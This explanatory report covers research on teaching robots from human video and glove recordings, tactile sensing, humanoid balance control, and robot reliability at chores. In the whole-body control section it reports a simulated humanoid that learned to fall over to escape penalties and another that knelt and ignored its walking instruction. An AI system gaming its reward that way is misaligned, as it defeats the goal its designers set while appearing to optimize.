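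In December 2025, Physical Intelligence directly tested whether robots can learn skills from recordings of people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al., 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers started with several versions of one model, each already trained on more varied robot data than the last. They trained each version once on robot data for a set of tasks and, separately, on the same data plus human recordings, then compared the results.

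The human recordings totaled only 14 hours and came from people wearing one camera on the head and one on each wrist. Each task included something that appeared only in the human data. For example, the robot data showed how to put eggs in a carton, but only the human data showed how to sort them into two cartons by color.

| Task | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
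| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

These figures are for the model with the most robot experience. Human recordings didn't help when the model had no robot pretraining, or when it was pretrained on a quarter of the variety in the company's data for its main robots. On the dresser task, they still didn't help at half the variety and may have done some harm. The benefit became clear at about three-quarters, and it grew when the company added data from other types of robot.

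The researchers also looked at the model's internal signals, as Cai and colleagues had. Human and robot data formed separate clusters when the model had little robot pretraining, but the clusters merged as robot pretraining increased, without any special penalty. A model trained on many robot bodies may process human data as if it came from another robot.

This is good evidence that people can teach robots, as the founders claim, and that teleoperation is still necessary. Physical Intelligence has invested heavily in robot data, so it has a reason to favor the second conclusion, but it also reported that human recordings worked about as well as a similar amount of new data from the robot itself on the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing tables, robot data did much better, at 65% against 25%. That 25% is hard to reconcile with the 63% in the table above, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

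The robot had never been in the "new home", but people had recorded themselves doing the chore there. The test therefore shows that a few hours of recording can prepare a robot for a particular kitchen, but it doesn't show whether recordings from many other kitchens would do the same.

### Larger experiments in 2026

The founders have far more than fourteen hours of recordings in mind. Zheng and colleagues used 20,854 hours, mostly of people going about ordinary activities in homes, shops and factories. Their robot had two arms, hands with 22 independent joints each, and wheels that the researchers kept still. They tested it on five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing liquid into a syringe.

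Each increase in human data, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, improved the robot's performance. The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell along an almost perfectly regular curve, and lower error was associated with better results on the real robot. Pretraining on human data, combined with a small set of matched human and robot recordings, raised the average success rate by 54 percentage points over a model without pretraining.

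Kareer and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from human data without a lot of robot pretraining. But they added a few hours of human data at the end of training, while Zheng and colleagues started with thousands of hours. A small amount of human data may help only a model that has already learned how robots move, whereas a very large amount might provide much of that foundation itself. If so, the founders' route could work for a company that starts with little robot data.

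The Nvidia team still needed data from robots. The matched recordings included 4 hours of teleoperation across 344 tasks, and most of the five test tasks had another 100 robot demonstrations. The robot folded shirts with up to 88% success after a single demonstration, but the matched recordings included other kinds of folding. Zheng and colleagues write that human data amplifies robot data "rather than replacing" it.

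The closest comparison of the two sources so far is by Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*. They trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. Both copies then received the same 1,500 robot demonstrations covering 15 tasks. The researchers measured how well each predicted a robot's actions, with lower numbers being better:

| First 5,000 hours of training | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 other tasks |
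|---|---|---|
| Human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Human video and robot data gave similar results on familiar tasks, but human video was about 20% better on unfamiliar ones. On those, the error stayed near 0.025 whether the model had 100 hours of robot data or 5,000, which looks a lot like the dead end Pinto describes.

One explanation is that the human videos were more varied. Most of the robot data came from laboratories with a limited range of objects, whereas the researchers chose the human videos for their diversity. They also kept the robot pretraining tasks separate from the test tasks, while the videos of everyday life may well have shown people doing some of the test tasks. Perhaps recordings of teleoperated robots in 1,000 different homes would have worked just as well as recordings of people. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the diversity of human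 recordings affects a robot's success separately from the number of hours.

Predicting a robot's actions accurately also doesn't guarantee that the robot can complete a task. Ma and colleagues did test a real robot on three tasks. With objects it hadn't seen before, it succeeded 90% of the time after human pretraining and never without it. But the model without human pretraining had no robot pretraining either, so the test doesn't show that human data works better than robot data, though someone who read only the abstract could easily think it does.

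Performance improves steadily but slowly with more data. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours of human video, a 50-fold increase, cut the error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.0234 to 0.0204. The trend is roughly logarithmic, so multiplying the data by the same factor again would reduce the error by about the same amount. That would take 250,000 hours of video. A university with a few headsets could not realistically collect that much, but the 100,000 glasses wearers imagined earlier could do it in 25 days if a tenth of their recordings were usable.

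Ma and colleagues list one public collection with more than 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers wearing head-mounted cameras. The largest public set in their list with data only from real robots has about 3,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* describes a project called Dyna-2 that trained on a million hours of human video and reported better predictions and better results on real robots.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), another study from November, measured success directly. The researchers increased the human recordings in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours, while keeping the robot data and the amount of training the same. The robot's success rate on four real tasks, with 20 attempts at each, rose at every step and hadn't leveled off by the end.

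None of these 2026 studies reports a direct attempt to repeat one of the founders' experiments. The founders' general finding that human recordings help robots in unfamiliar situations has held up well across different laboratories, models and robots. The more ambitious claim that robots can learn without teleoperation has much less support, though *HumanEgo* adds another example of a robot, this time with two arms, that learned from minutes of video recorded with glasses.

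Researchers have also begun to apply this training to robots that walk. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) proposes collecting a modest number of robot demonstrations in the laboratory and many human ones elsewhere. It describes a 1.3-meter humanoid that walked and handled objects outside the laboratory after such training. Seven months later, *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) described a version that needed no robot demonstrations of the task. That version still relied on a Physical Intelligence model trained on robot data and on a separate program already trained to control the body. The remaining need for robot data seems to be moving, as the founders' business case requires, from individual tasks to general training, which a developer has to pay for only once.

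### Human recordings against teleoperation

The founders need to show that spending a dollar on recording people produces a more capable robot than spending it on teleoperation. None of these experiments measured that. Kareer and colleagues compared similar amounts of human and robot data, and Ma and colleagues compared equal hours, but neither compared equal budgets or used homes where nobody had recorded anything.

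Human recordings would have a large price advantage in such a comparison. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a human demonstration of the pouring task costs about 3 cents and a teleoperated one about 21. Ma and colleagues put the price of even a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000. If the station lasts 4,000 hours, it adds another 5 cents per demonstration, so a company could buy nearly ten human demonstrations for the price of one teleoperated one. The difference would be smaller if the recordings needed a lot of sorting and labeling, and larger if the robot were an expensive humanoid.

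To find out whether ten human demonstrations are worth more than one from a robot, a laboratory could take a single pretrained model and adapt it in three ways on the same budget:

- It could spend everything on teleoperation, in as many different homes as the money allows.
- It could spend everything on recordings of people, apart from a small, fixed set of robot demonstrations to introduce the model to its new body.
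- It could split the money evenly.

The same robot would then do the same chores with each of the three resulting policies, in homes that appeared in none of the data. The chores should include some that the robot has never performed, because that is where Cai and colleagues found the limit of human data. The second option would also be worth running twice, once with people demonstrating chores on request and once with people going about their day, because the founders' hopes for scale depend on the latter kind of recording.

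A laboratory would have to run many more attempts than usual. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. To reliably tell a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, a laboratory would need around 350 attempts with each, or 7 in each of 50 homes. That would be slow and expensive for a university, but not for Meta.

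If the policy trained mostly on recordings of people won clearly, even on new chores, the founders would be right about where the data should come from. If the even split won, that would support Wang's more careful view that robots need both kinds of data, and finding the best ratio would become an engineering question. But if teleoperation in many homes did just as well for the same money, the problem with today's robot data would be that it comes from too few places, and a rival with enough robots and operators could fix that without recording people.

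## Touch and balance, which recordings of people do not capture

A video of someone lifting an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. When people reach down for something, they also push their hips back to avoid tipping over, and a camera in their glasses records almost none of this. A robot that copied only the visible movement could crush the egg or fall forward.

Pinto's group worked on touch and Wang's on balance before Meta bought ARI. Touch is probably the more serious gap for the founders' plan. After training a robot to keep its balance, a developer can reuse the result for many jobs, but how hard the robot should press depends on the task and the object.

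### How hard to hold an egg

An egg weighs about 60 grams, and two fingers hold it up by friction alone. To stop it slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = m · g / (2 · μ)

where m is the egg's mass, g is the strength of gravity and μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction, which expresses how well the fingers grip the shell. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with about 0.6 newtons, roughly the weight of the egg itself. If the shell is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the force rises to about 1.5 newtons. The two grips would look the same on video.

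People squeeze harder when they feel the egg start to slide, without calculating any of this. To do the same, a robot has to measure both the force pressing into its fingertip (the normal force) and the force pulling sideways along it (the shear force). The egg slips when the shear force exceeds μ times the normal force.

### Magnets in a soft skin

In 2024, Pinto's group introduced AnySkin, a replaceable rubber skin containing magnetic particles. *eFlesh* (Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rubber with a springy plastic lattice that a hobbyist's 3D printer can make. The printer pauses halfway through so someone can insert four ordinary magnets, which cost less than $5 in total.

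When something presses on the lattice, it squashes and the magnets move. A circuit board underneath has five magnetometers, each of which measures the magnetic field in three directions. That gives 15 numbers, and a small neural network f turns the change in them, ΔB, into the place and depth of the contact:

(x, y, z) = f(ΔB)

To train the network, the researchers had a robot arm press a rounded tip into the sensor 4,500 times at known positions. They kept the last of five rounds for testing, because soft sensors' readings drift with use. The network located the contact to within about 0.5 millimeters. Similar networks estimated pressing forces of up to 30 newtons with a typical error of 0.27 newtons, and sideways forces with an error of 0.12 newtons.

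An error of 0.27 newtons is nearly half the force needed to hold a dry egg, although the error may be smaller for light grips. Sensitivity is less of a problem. The softest version of eFlesh responds clearly to 0.04 newtons, while AnySkin needs 0.64.

The sensor produces only 15 readings, so it is still crude compared with a human fingertip. The standard eFlesh block is 4 centimeters wide and 2.4 centimeters thick, though the group has made versions small enough to fit on a robot's fingertips.

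The researchers also tested whether the sensor could detect slipping. A person slowly tugged at objects in a robot's grip, and a simple program used the sensor's readings to judge when they were slipping. It was right 95% of the time on 20 objects that were new to it. However, a slow tug lasting a second or two is easier to detect than the sudden slide of a wet glass.

Magnetic skins also respond to other magnets, including those in the next finger. Pattabiraman and colleagues reduced this interference by pointing neighboring magnets in opposite directions so that their fields largely cancel outside the sensor. With this arrangement, a phone held close by disturbed the readings no more than a dent less than a millimeter deep would. The researchers warn that the fields around servers and power equipment may be stronger, which could matter for the robots Meta uses in its data centers.

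Some company databases credit eFlesh to ARI, but all six authors list New York University as their affiliation, and none lists ARI. The paper came out in June 2025, a month or two after ARI's reported founding, so most of the work must be older than the company. The designs and code are free to download, so Meta didn't have to buy anything to use them.

### What touch adds to cameras

Pattabiraman and colleagues then trained an arm with a two-fingered gripper on four tasks, using 24 to 48 teleoperated demonstrations for each. One policy received images from four cameras, and the other also received readings from an eFlesh sensor on each finger.

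| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 10/30 | 25/30 |
| Insert a power plug | 14/30 | 28/30 |
| Erase a whiteboard | 17/30 | 29/30 |
| Swipe a credit card | 19/30 | 27/30 |
| All tasks | 60/120 | 109/120 |

Touch raised the success rate from 50% to 91%. With touch, the robot felt around for the socket opening before pushing the plug in, whereas with cameras alone it pushed down wherever the plug first made contact. At the whiteboard, the camera-only policy found the scribble but often started wiping before the eraser touched the board, or kept pressing after it did.

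The researchers chose tasks that need touch, so the gain would be smaller for a task like putting a towel in a basket. The experiment is strong evidence that robots benefit from touch, but all the touch data came from the robot's own sensors during teleoperation, so it doesn't show that robots can get that data from recordings of people.

Cameras also miss weight. The Robot Report's *RLWRLD releases RLDX-1, a dexterity-first foundation model for robot hands* (2026) gives the example of a coffee pot, which looks the same as it gets lighter but puts less strain on the wrist. RLWRLD, a South Korean company, built a model with separate inputs for touch and for the twisting force in the joints. The company reports nearly 90% success on a set of humanoid tasks where other leading models stayed below 30%. Those tasks also tested memory and the tracking of moving objects, so the improvement can't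 be attributed to touch alone.

### Recording what a person feels

Collecting touch data from people requires sensors on their hands. In *Feel the Force* (2025), by Adeniji, Chen and colleagues, including Pinto, the demonstrator wore a glove with an AnySkin-type sensor only on the thumb, and the robot had a matching sensor on one side of its gripper.

Two fixed cameras tracked the hand, and the researchers recorded 30 demonstrations per task without using a robot.

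The policy learned to predict where the hand would go and how hard it would press. On the robot, a simple controller then adjusted the gripper until the measured force matched the prediction:

g_new = g + k · (F_wanted − F_measured)

Here, g is how far the gripper has closed, and k is a small constant. If the policy sets a target force of 0.8 newtons and the sensor measures 0.5, the gripper closes slightly and the sensor measures again. Once the measured force is close enough to the target, the policy outputs the next movement.

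For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of system on 30 teleoperated demonstrations per task. They also used the glove recordings to train a policy that received force readings but could only fully open or fully close the gripper.

| Task | Glove recordings | Teleoperation | Glove recordings, open or closed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put soft bread on a plate | 13/15 | 5/15 | 0/15 |
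| Take one plastic cup from a stack | 9/15 | 4/15 | 0/15 |
| Put an egg in a pot | 13/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 |
| Put a bag of chips on a plate | 10/15 | 3/15 | 0/15 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 13/15 | 9/15 | 11/15 |
| All tasks | 58/75 | 21/75 | 11/75 |

This is some of the best evidence for the founders' view of teleoperation. With the same number of demonstrations, the glove recordings gave a 77% success rate, compared with 28% for teleoperation. A likely reason is that people wearing the glove picked the egg up directly, while the teleoperators couldn't feel it and had to judge their grip by eye, so their force data was poor.

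The last column shows that a force sensor is of little use if the gripper can't act on its readings. But every policy in the comparison received touch data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much touch adds to vision.

The system was also far from suited to everyday recording. Its cameras had to stay in place, and its sensor combined pressing and sideways forces into a single number, which discarded the information most useful for detecting a slip.

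Meta had its own project of this kind before it bought ARI. *OSMO* (2025), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and two universities, describes a glove with 12 sensors across the fingertips and palm, each measuring force in three directions. The person and the robot hand wear the same glove, so the policy receives similar images and touch readings from both. A policy trained only on human demonstrations succeeded 72% of the time on a wiping task, better than policies that relied on vision.

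More human touch data seems to help a great deal. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports testing a robot on turning a page, screwing in a light bulb and flipping a switch. The researchers used 150 robot demonstrations per task and varied the amount of human data. Average success rose from 0% with no human recordings to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000, and it was still climbing. Human recordings alone gave 0%, so the robot needed some data of its own, like most robots that learned from video.

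Touch can also correct video, which often doesn't show exactly where a finger meets an object because the hand blocks the view. *Ego2Real* (2026) used touch readings to correct the reconstructed positions of hands and objects before training a two-handed robot. The robot then rotated a box in every attempt, but never succeeded when trained on the uncorrected positions. It also passed a bottle between its hands, a harder task, in 12 of 15 attempts. An earlier method succeeded in only 2 with the same corrected data, so the corrections alone weren't enough.

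### Why a robot can't just copy a person's posture

A standing robot tips over if its center of mass stays outside the area its feet cover. Take a robot of 48 kilograms, the reported weight of Meta's Max, and suppose that half of this is above the waist. If the robot bends toward a low shelf and its upper half moves forward by 30 centimeters, the center of mass of the whole robot moves by

24 × 0.30 / 48 = 0.15 meters

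That could put it at the tips of the robot's toes, before the robot has picked anything up. A person would push the hips back without thinking. A robot with heavier arms or shorter feet needs a different correction, so even a complete recording of the person's body wouldn't show the right one.

Whole-body control deals with this, and researchers now usually train it by reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulated robot receives a human movement to follow and earns a reward for staying close to it. Shortened to a few of its terms, the reward that Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ExBody2*, used looks like this:

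r = 3 · exp(−0.7 · |q_ref − q|) + 6 · exp(−4 · |v_ref − v|) + exp(−|b_ref − b|) − 0.1 · |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|² − 2 · s

Here, q_ref is the set of joint angles from the human recording, converted to the robot's proportions, and q is the robot's actual joint angles. The first term is worth 3 points if they match and about 1.5 if the total error is 1 radian (about 57 degrees). Other groups often square the error, which makes small mistakes matter less. The second term does the same for the robot's velocity, v, and the third for the tilt of its body, b, which helps it stay upright.

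The last two terms are penalties. One discourages sudden changes in the commands a, which waste effort and make a real robot shake. The other subtracts 2 points when the robot stumbles, meaning a foot hits something sideways much harder than it presses on the ground (s is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise). The full reward also penalizes rapid acceleration and bending joints past their limits.

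Small mistakes in this design can have strange results. In *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024), one version of the robot learned to fall over immediately, because falling ended the attempt before it could collect more penalties. Another version knelt, which kept it very stable, and ignored the instruction to walk.

### From the simulator to a real floor

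As with the simulated kitchens, researchers vary friction and weight during this training, and they also vary motor strength. One simulated robot might stand on a slippery floor with an extra kilogram in its chest, while the next has good grip but a weak knee motor.

A policy can do better still if it works out which conditions it is in. Ji and colleagues first trained a "teacher" that could read the friction and motor strength directly from the simulator. They then trained a "student" that saw only what a real robot's sensors provide, including a short history of recent movements. If a foot slides farther than expected, for example, the history contains evidence of a slippery floor. Training made the student's actions, a, match the teacher's, â:

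L = ‖ a − â ‖²

The student controlled the simulated robot during this training, and the teacher supplied the right action for whatever situation the student got into, so the student also learned to recover from its own mistakes. Leaving this step out raised the average joint error in simulation by nearly 40%.

### How Wang's group got from dancing to picking things up

The group's first system of this kind, ExBody, controlled a Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 meters tall. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 780 clips of human movement, less than four hours in total. Only the upper body copied the people, while the legs just had to move at the right speed and keep the robot upright. When the legs also had to copy the people, the H1 did worse on every measure and would take several steps where the person had taken one.

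The real robot performed 14 movements, including a hug and a Russian dance, and its body tilted by only about 3 degrees on average. The researchers noted that falls sometimes broke parts.

A few months later, the group worked on the arms and hands separately. In *Open-TeleVision*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) used a headset to teleoperate two humanoids, an H1 and a GR-1. The GR-1 is made by Fourier, which later built Max with Meta. After training on the recordings, the H1 picked up drink cans in 92% of attempts and sorted them correctly in 88%. It also folded a towel in all five attempts. With a single camera view instead of stereo, the success rate for picking up cans halved. But neither robot used its legs, and the operator saw the cans through the headset without feeling their weight or resistance.

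With ExBody2, the group returned to copying the whole body, on a smaller robot, the Unitree G1. On real movements such as walking, squatting and dancing, ExBody2's average joint error was about 6 degrees, compared with 12 for ExBody. Much of the improvement was in the legs.

Training on more recordings can also make a robot less accurate. In the ExBody2 experiments, a policy trained on 250 chosen movements followed a collection of 1,919 more accurately than a policy trained on all 1,919. The full collection included somersaults and other movements the robot couldn't do, and trying to copy them made it worse at the rest. Ji and colleagues therefore automatically removed movements that the robot's legs couldn't follow.

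Dancing is of limited use in a kitchen, and the human recordings contained few examples of people bending and twisting while they used their hands. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AMO*, therefore took only the arm movements from recordings. They combined these with random torso positions and had a computer calculate suitable leg positions by minimizing a cost with five parts:

L = L_pose + L_effort + L_balance + L_torso + L_height

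The terms penalize awkward poses, large motor forces, a center of mass in the wrong place, and deviations from the requested torso angle or height. This calculation is too slow to run while a robot is moving, so the researchers trained a network to reproduce its results instantly. A second network, trained in simulation, used those results as a guide while it kept the robot balanced and walking.

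In simulation, the G1 could now bend forward by 90 degrees, compared with 27 under ExBody2. Its waist motor allows only 30 degrees, so the hips and legs had to supply the rest. It could also crouch lower than it had in training.

On the real robot, Li and colleagues recorded 50 teleoperated demonstrations for each task and trained a policy to repeat it. The robot picked up a paper bag in 8 of 10 attempts, carried it in 8 and put it down in 9. If those stages were independent, it would complete the whole task a little under 60% of the time. It picked up a bottle in 7 of 10 attempts and threw it in the trash in all 10. These results are good for a humanoid standing on its own legs, but not good enough for a commercial product.

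AMO moved the robot's arms without accounting for balance, so the robot couldn't throw out an arm to steady itself as a person would. Gifts from three companies, including Meta, helped fund the work a year before Meta hired the group's leader.

### Larger controllers in 2025 and 2026

AMO's designers relied less on recordings of people because the recordings lacked the right movements. Nvidia's researchers instead collected far more recordings. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the G1 on 700 hours of motion capture, which records the position of the whole body. Training took a week on 128 graphics processors. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, that comes to about $54,000, so computing costs wouldn't stop Meta or a well-funded start-up from doing the same.

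A real G1 followed 123 of 124 varied movements, compared with all 124 in simulation. The gap is impressively small, but the test was lenient. In simulation, the researchers counted a movement as a failure only if the height of the robot's body, hands or feet was off by more than 25 centimeters. The average position error on the real robot was about 2.6 centimeters. Contact with the floor is still harder to simulate than arm movement, and the error at the feet was 5.4 centimeters, almost twice as large as in simulation.

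Other groups improved on this in 2026. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026) reports that a teleoperated G1 did better with its method than with SONIC on three pickup tasks. The difference was largest when the robot had to kneel and lift a can from the floor.

Uneven surfaces are harder. In *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026), a new controller followed 96.3% of movements on flat ground and 81.3% on uneven terrain, where three earlier controllers followed only 14% to 19%. One of the paper's robots carried a case while stepping onto and off a platform. A robot's success on flat floors is little evidence that it can handle stairs, which are one of the few good reasons for a household robot to have legs.

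These controllers make balance manageable for the founders. A policy trained on glasses recordings can set where the hands should go, and a separate controller can compute the leg movements. The developer must retrain that controller for a new robot body, but not for every chore. However, the controller's training recordings must show the whole body, so glasses alone won't supply them.

### How much of Brooks's objection is left

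Brooks argued that skilled hands depend on touch and that nobody has a good way to record it. The experiments with plugs and whiteboards support his claim that touch is necessary. The glove experiments weaken his claim about recording, because researchers recorded what a person's hand felt and a robot used that data to lift an egg.

But they did so on a small scale. Adeniji and colleagues used 30 demonstrations per task, while the largest video experiments use thousands of hours of video. None of these robots has done anything like lighting a match, which is Brooks's example. A robot that presses on an egg with the right force may still use the wrong force on a peach.

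Some evidence also suggests that robots can get part of the missing information from ordinary video. Researchers record touch and video together, then train a model to guess the touch from the video. In *Ego2Contact* (2026), adding such guesses to the training data raised the success rate of real robot hands from 27.5% to 45%, though the robots still wore touch-sensing gloves. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes policies that learn from touch but later work with cameras alone. In simulation, they lifted a bottle in 96% of attempts but completed another bottle task in only 37%.

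Adeniji and colleagues found a similar hint in a test. When they hid the force readings from the policy, it still specified a suitable force, and the robot lifted a piece of bread in all ten attempts. However, the controller that closed the gripper needed the force sensor. People, too, can often judge by sight how firmly to hold something and then correct their grip when they feel it.

Brooks's readers who compared touch to language could therefore be partly right. Perhaps a model could learn what contact looks like from a modest amount of touch data, then learn the rest from video. But somebody would still have to record the touch data, and the robot would probably need a sensor in its hand to correct mistakes.

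### The cost of adding touch

The parts are cheap, but few people would cook or wash dishes in a glove full of sensors unless Meta paid them. Someone may wear smart glasses all day without being paid, because the glasses also take photographs and play music.

Meta might not need many such people. If 1,000 of them wore gloves for an hour a day, they would record 365,000 hours a year. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, this would cost $7.3 million plus the gloves, compared with $730 million to pay 100,000 glasses wearers. Touch data is therefore affordable if only a small share of the recordings needs it. If every hour of video needed it, the founders would lose most of the advantage of collecting data from ordinary life.

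Recordings also have to work with more than one sensor. A robot with a different skin can't use raw readings from a magnetic skin. *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) proposes recording force in newtons instead, and describes a robot hand that estimates its own force without touch sensors. This could make human data usable on many robots, but an estimate from the motors is unlikely to show where on the fingertip an object is touching.

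Soft skins on the robot wear out and need replacing. The reported changes to Max's hands are mechanical, and it isn't known whether they include touch sensors. Leaving out the sensors would save money on each robot but limit what the ARI team could do with touch data.

### A test of video against touch

A laboratory could settle much of the argument by training one model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of glasses video. At each size, it would make three versions:

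- One would learn from video alone.
- One would also learn from touch data guessed from the video.
- One would also learn from real glove recordings covering about 1% of the hours.

All three would receive the same small set of robot demonstrations and run on the same hand. Its touch sensors would be on only for the versions trained to use them. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) describes suitable controls for comparing policies with and without touch, including the same demonstrations, starting positions and number of attempts.

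The tasks should include some that are hard with numb fingers, such as lighting a match, and Bosworth's example of pulling keys out of a pocket. The laboratory should also time the robot, because a paying customer would notice if it were as slow as the woman with numb fingertips.

If the video-only version caught up as the hours of data increased, Brooks would be wrong about touch, and Meta could rely mainly on its glasses. If only the version with real glove data kept improving, the founders could still be right to learn from people, but Meta would have to pay some of them to wear gloves. The laboratory could then repeat the tasks with the same arms mounted on a humanoid's legs and on a wheeled base. Any drop in success on legs would show how much of the balance problem remains when the robot does real work.

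## How well robots now do paid work and housework

Warehouse robots do useful work with grippers and suction cups that are much less capable than human hands. Their owners care mainly about how often the robots finish the job, how long they take, and how often somebody has to step in. By those measures, robots in 2026 do a few narrow jobs well, but nobody can yet rely on one to clean a kitchen.

### From the laboratory to paid work

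In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks. They considered only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most of today's factory machines. They placed each task on a five-level scale based on the best-performing robot, humanoid or not.

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
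| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
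| Pilot deployment | Real work in limited places | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |

None of the six household tasks had left the laboratory by February 2026. Robots that mainly travel were further along than robots that mainly handle things, because a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Food delivery robots served paying customers but were still a pilot because they worked only in small zones of a few cities.

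The warehouse robots in production aren't humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks and stows items at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and alerts a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots are more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to apply learned skills to new objects and places, the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations involve a robot that has practiced one task in one place. For example, Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door, but the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. This is acceptable in a warehouse, where managers can arrange the work around the robot, but a family doesn't want to retrain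 its robot after buying new pans or a different duvet.

They treat speed as a smaller problem. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. A robot working 20 hours can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it takes no more than 2.5 times as long per task. Figure's humanoid, which sorted packages for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed, would do about five hours' worth of a person's work in a 20-hour day. At home, slowness matters less if the robot works while everyone is out.

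Factories have tried more humanoids since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that the Chinese company AGIBOT has put groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, but it gives no output figures. In Chinese garment factories, robots from a company called Aitu now separate pieces of fabric, which are hard to grip firmly without distorting them, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that robots in the car industry are still slower than people.

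### Why 95% isn't enough

Loading a dishwasher might take 20 steps, such as opening the door, pulling out the rack and placing each dish. Errors build up over these steps just as they do within a single movement. If a robot completes each step with probability p and can't fix its mistakes, it finishes all 20 with probability p²⁰. At 95% per step, it would finish about 36% of loads, and at 99%, about 82%. To finish 95% of loads, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

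Recovery changes this a great deal. Suppose the robot notices and undoes a share r of its failures, then tries the step again with the same chance of success. Its chance of eventually completing the step is

q = p / (1 − r · (1 − p))

With p at 95% and r at 50%, q comes to 97.4%. Raising q to the 20th power gives the chance of finishing the chore:

| Share of failures the robot can fix | 95% per step | 99% per step |
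|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 98% |

A robot that fails one step in 20 but usually recovers is more likely to finish a chore than one that fails one step in 100 and never recovers. This is one reason why the success rate for single movements is a poor predictor of success at a whole chore.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. A dropped plate may have broken. Retrying is especially difficult in cooking, because the food may burn before the robot finishes a second attempt. The robot also has to notice when something went wrong, without stopping to fix things that went right. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors that judge a robot policy's proposed actions. Newer models were better at recognizing actions that would fail, but overall the supervised robot did slightly worse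 than the policy running alone. The best supervisors helped on tasks that the policy couldn't manage by itself.

### Pinto's robots in strangers' homes

Pinto had tested robots in real homes well before he started ARI. For *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues in Pinto's group gave people a hand-held gripper with an iPhone attached and recorded 13 hours of household tasks in 22 New York homes. They then took a one-armed wheeled robot to 10 other homes. Someone demonstrated each new task with the gripper for about five minutes, and the model took another 15 minutes to adapt. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts across 109 tasks.

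This kind of recording falls between glasses video and teleoperation. The person moves freely and needs no robot, but holds a copy of the robot's gripper, so researchers don't have to translate hand movements into gripper movements.

In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) tried to do without the five minutes. They chose five tasks: opening doors, opening drawers, picking up tissues, picking up paper bags and standing fallen bottles upright. Using an improved gripper made from $25 of parts plus an iPhone, they collected about 1,000 demonstrations for most tasks, in about 40 places per task. They trained a separate policy for each task and tested it, without extra training, on new objects in five places that were not in its training data.

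The robot succeeded in 74.4% of first attempts. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge from the robot's camera images whether each attempt had completed the task. If it hadn't, the robot returned to its starting pose and tried again, up to ten times. This raised the success rate to 90%, and successful runs took 1.31 attempts on average.

If each try had an independent 74.4% chance of success, two tries would have been enough to reach 93%, and ten would have succeeded almost every time. Either the robot failed repeatedly on some drawers and bottles, or the checker counted some failures as successes. Retrying helps when a failure is due to chance, but not when the robot's policy can't grip a particular handle.

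Etukuru and colleagues also found that the variety of the recordings mattered more than their number, and that the choice of learning method mattered less than the data. Both findings fit the argument Pinto later made at ARI. But each policy handled only one short task. A robot that succeeded at each task 90% of the time would complete a chore made of 20 such tasks only 12% of the time.

### Newer robots in unfamiliar homes

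Later robots have taken on longer chores. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes, then showed it making beds and putting away clothes in homes it had not been trained on, but it often needed more than one try. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain write that the company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

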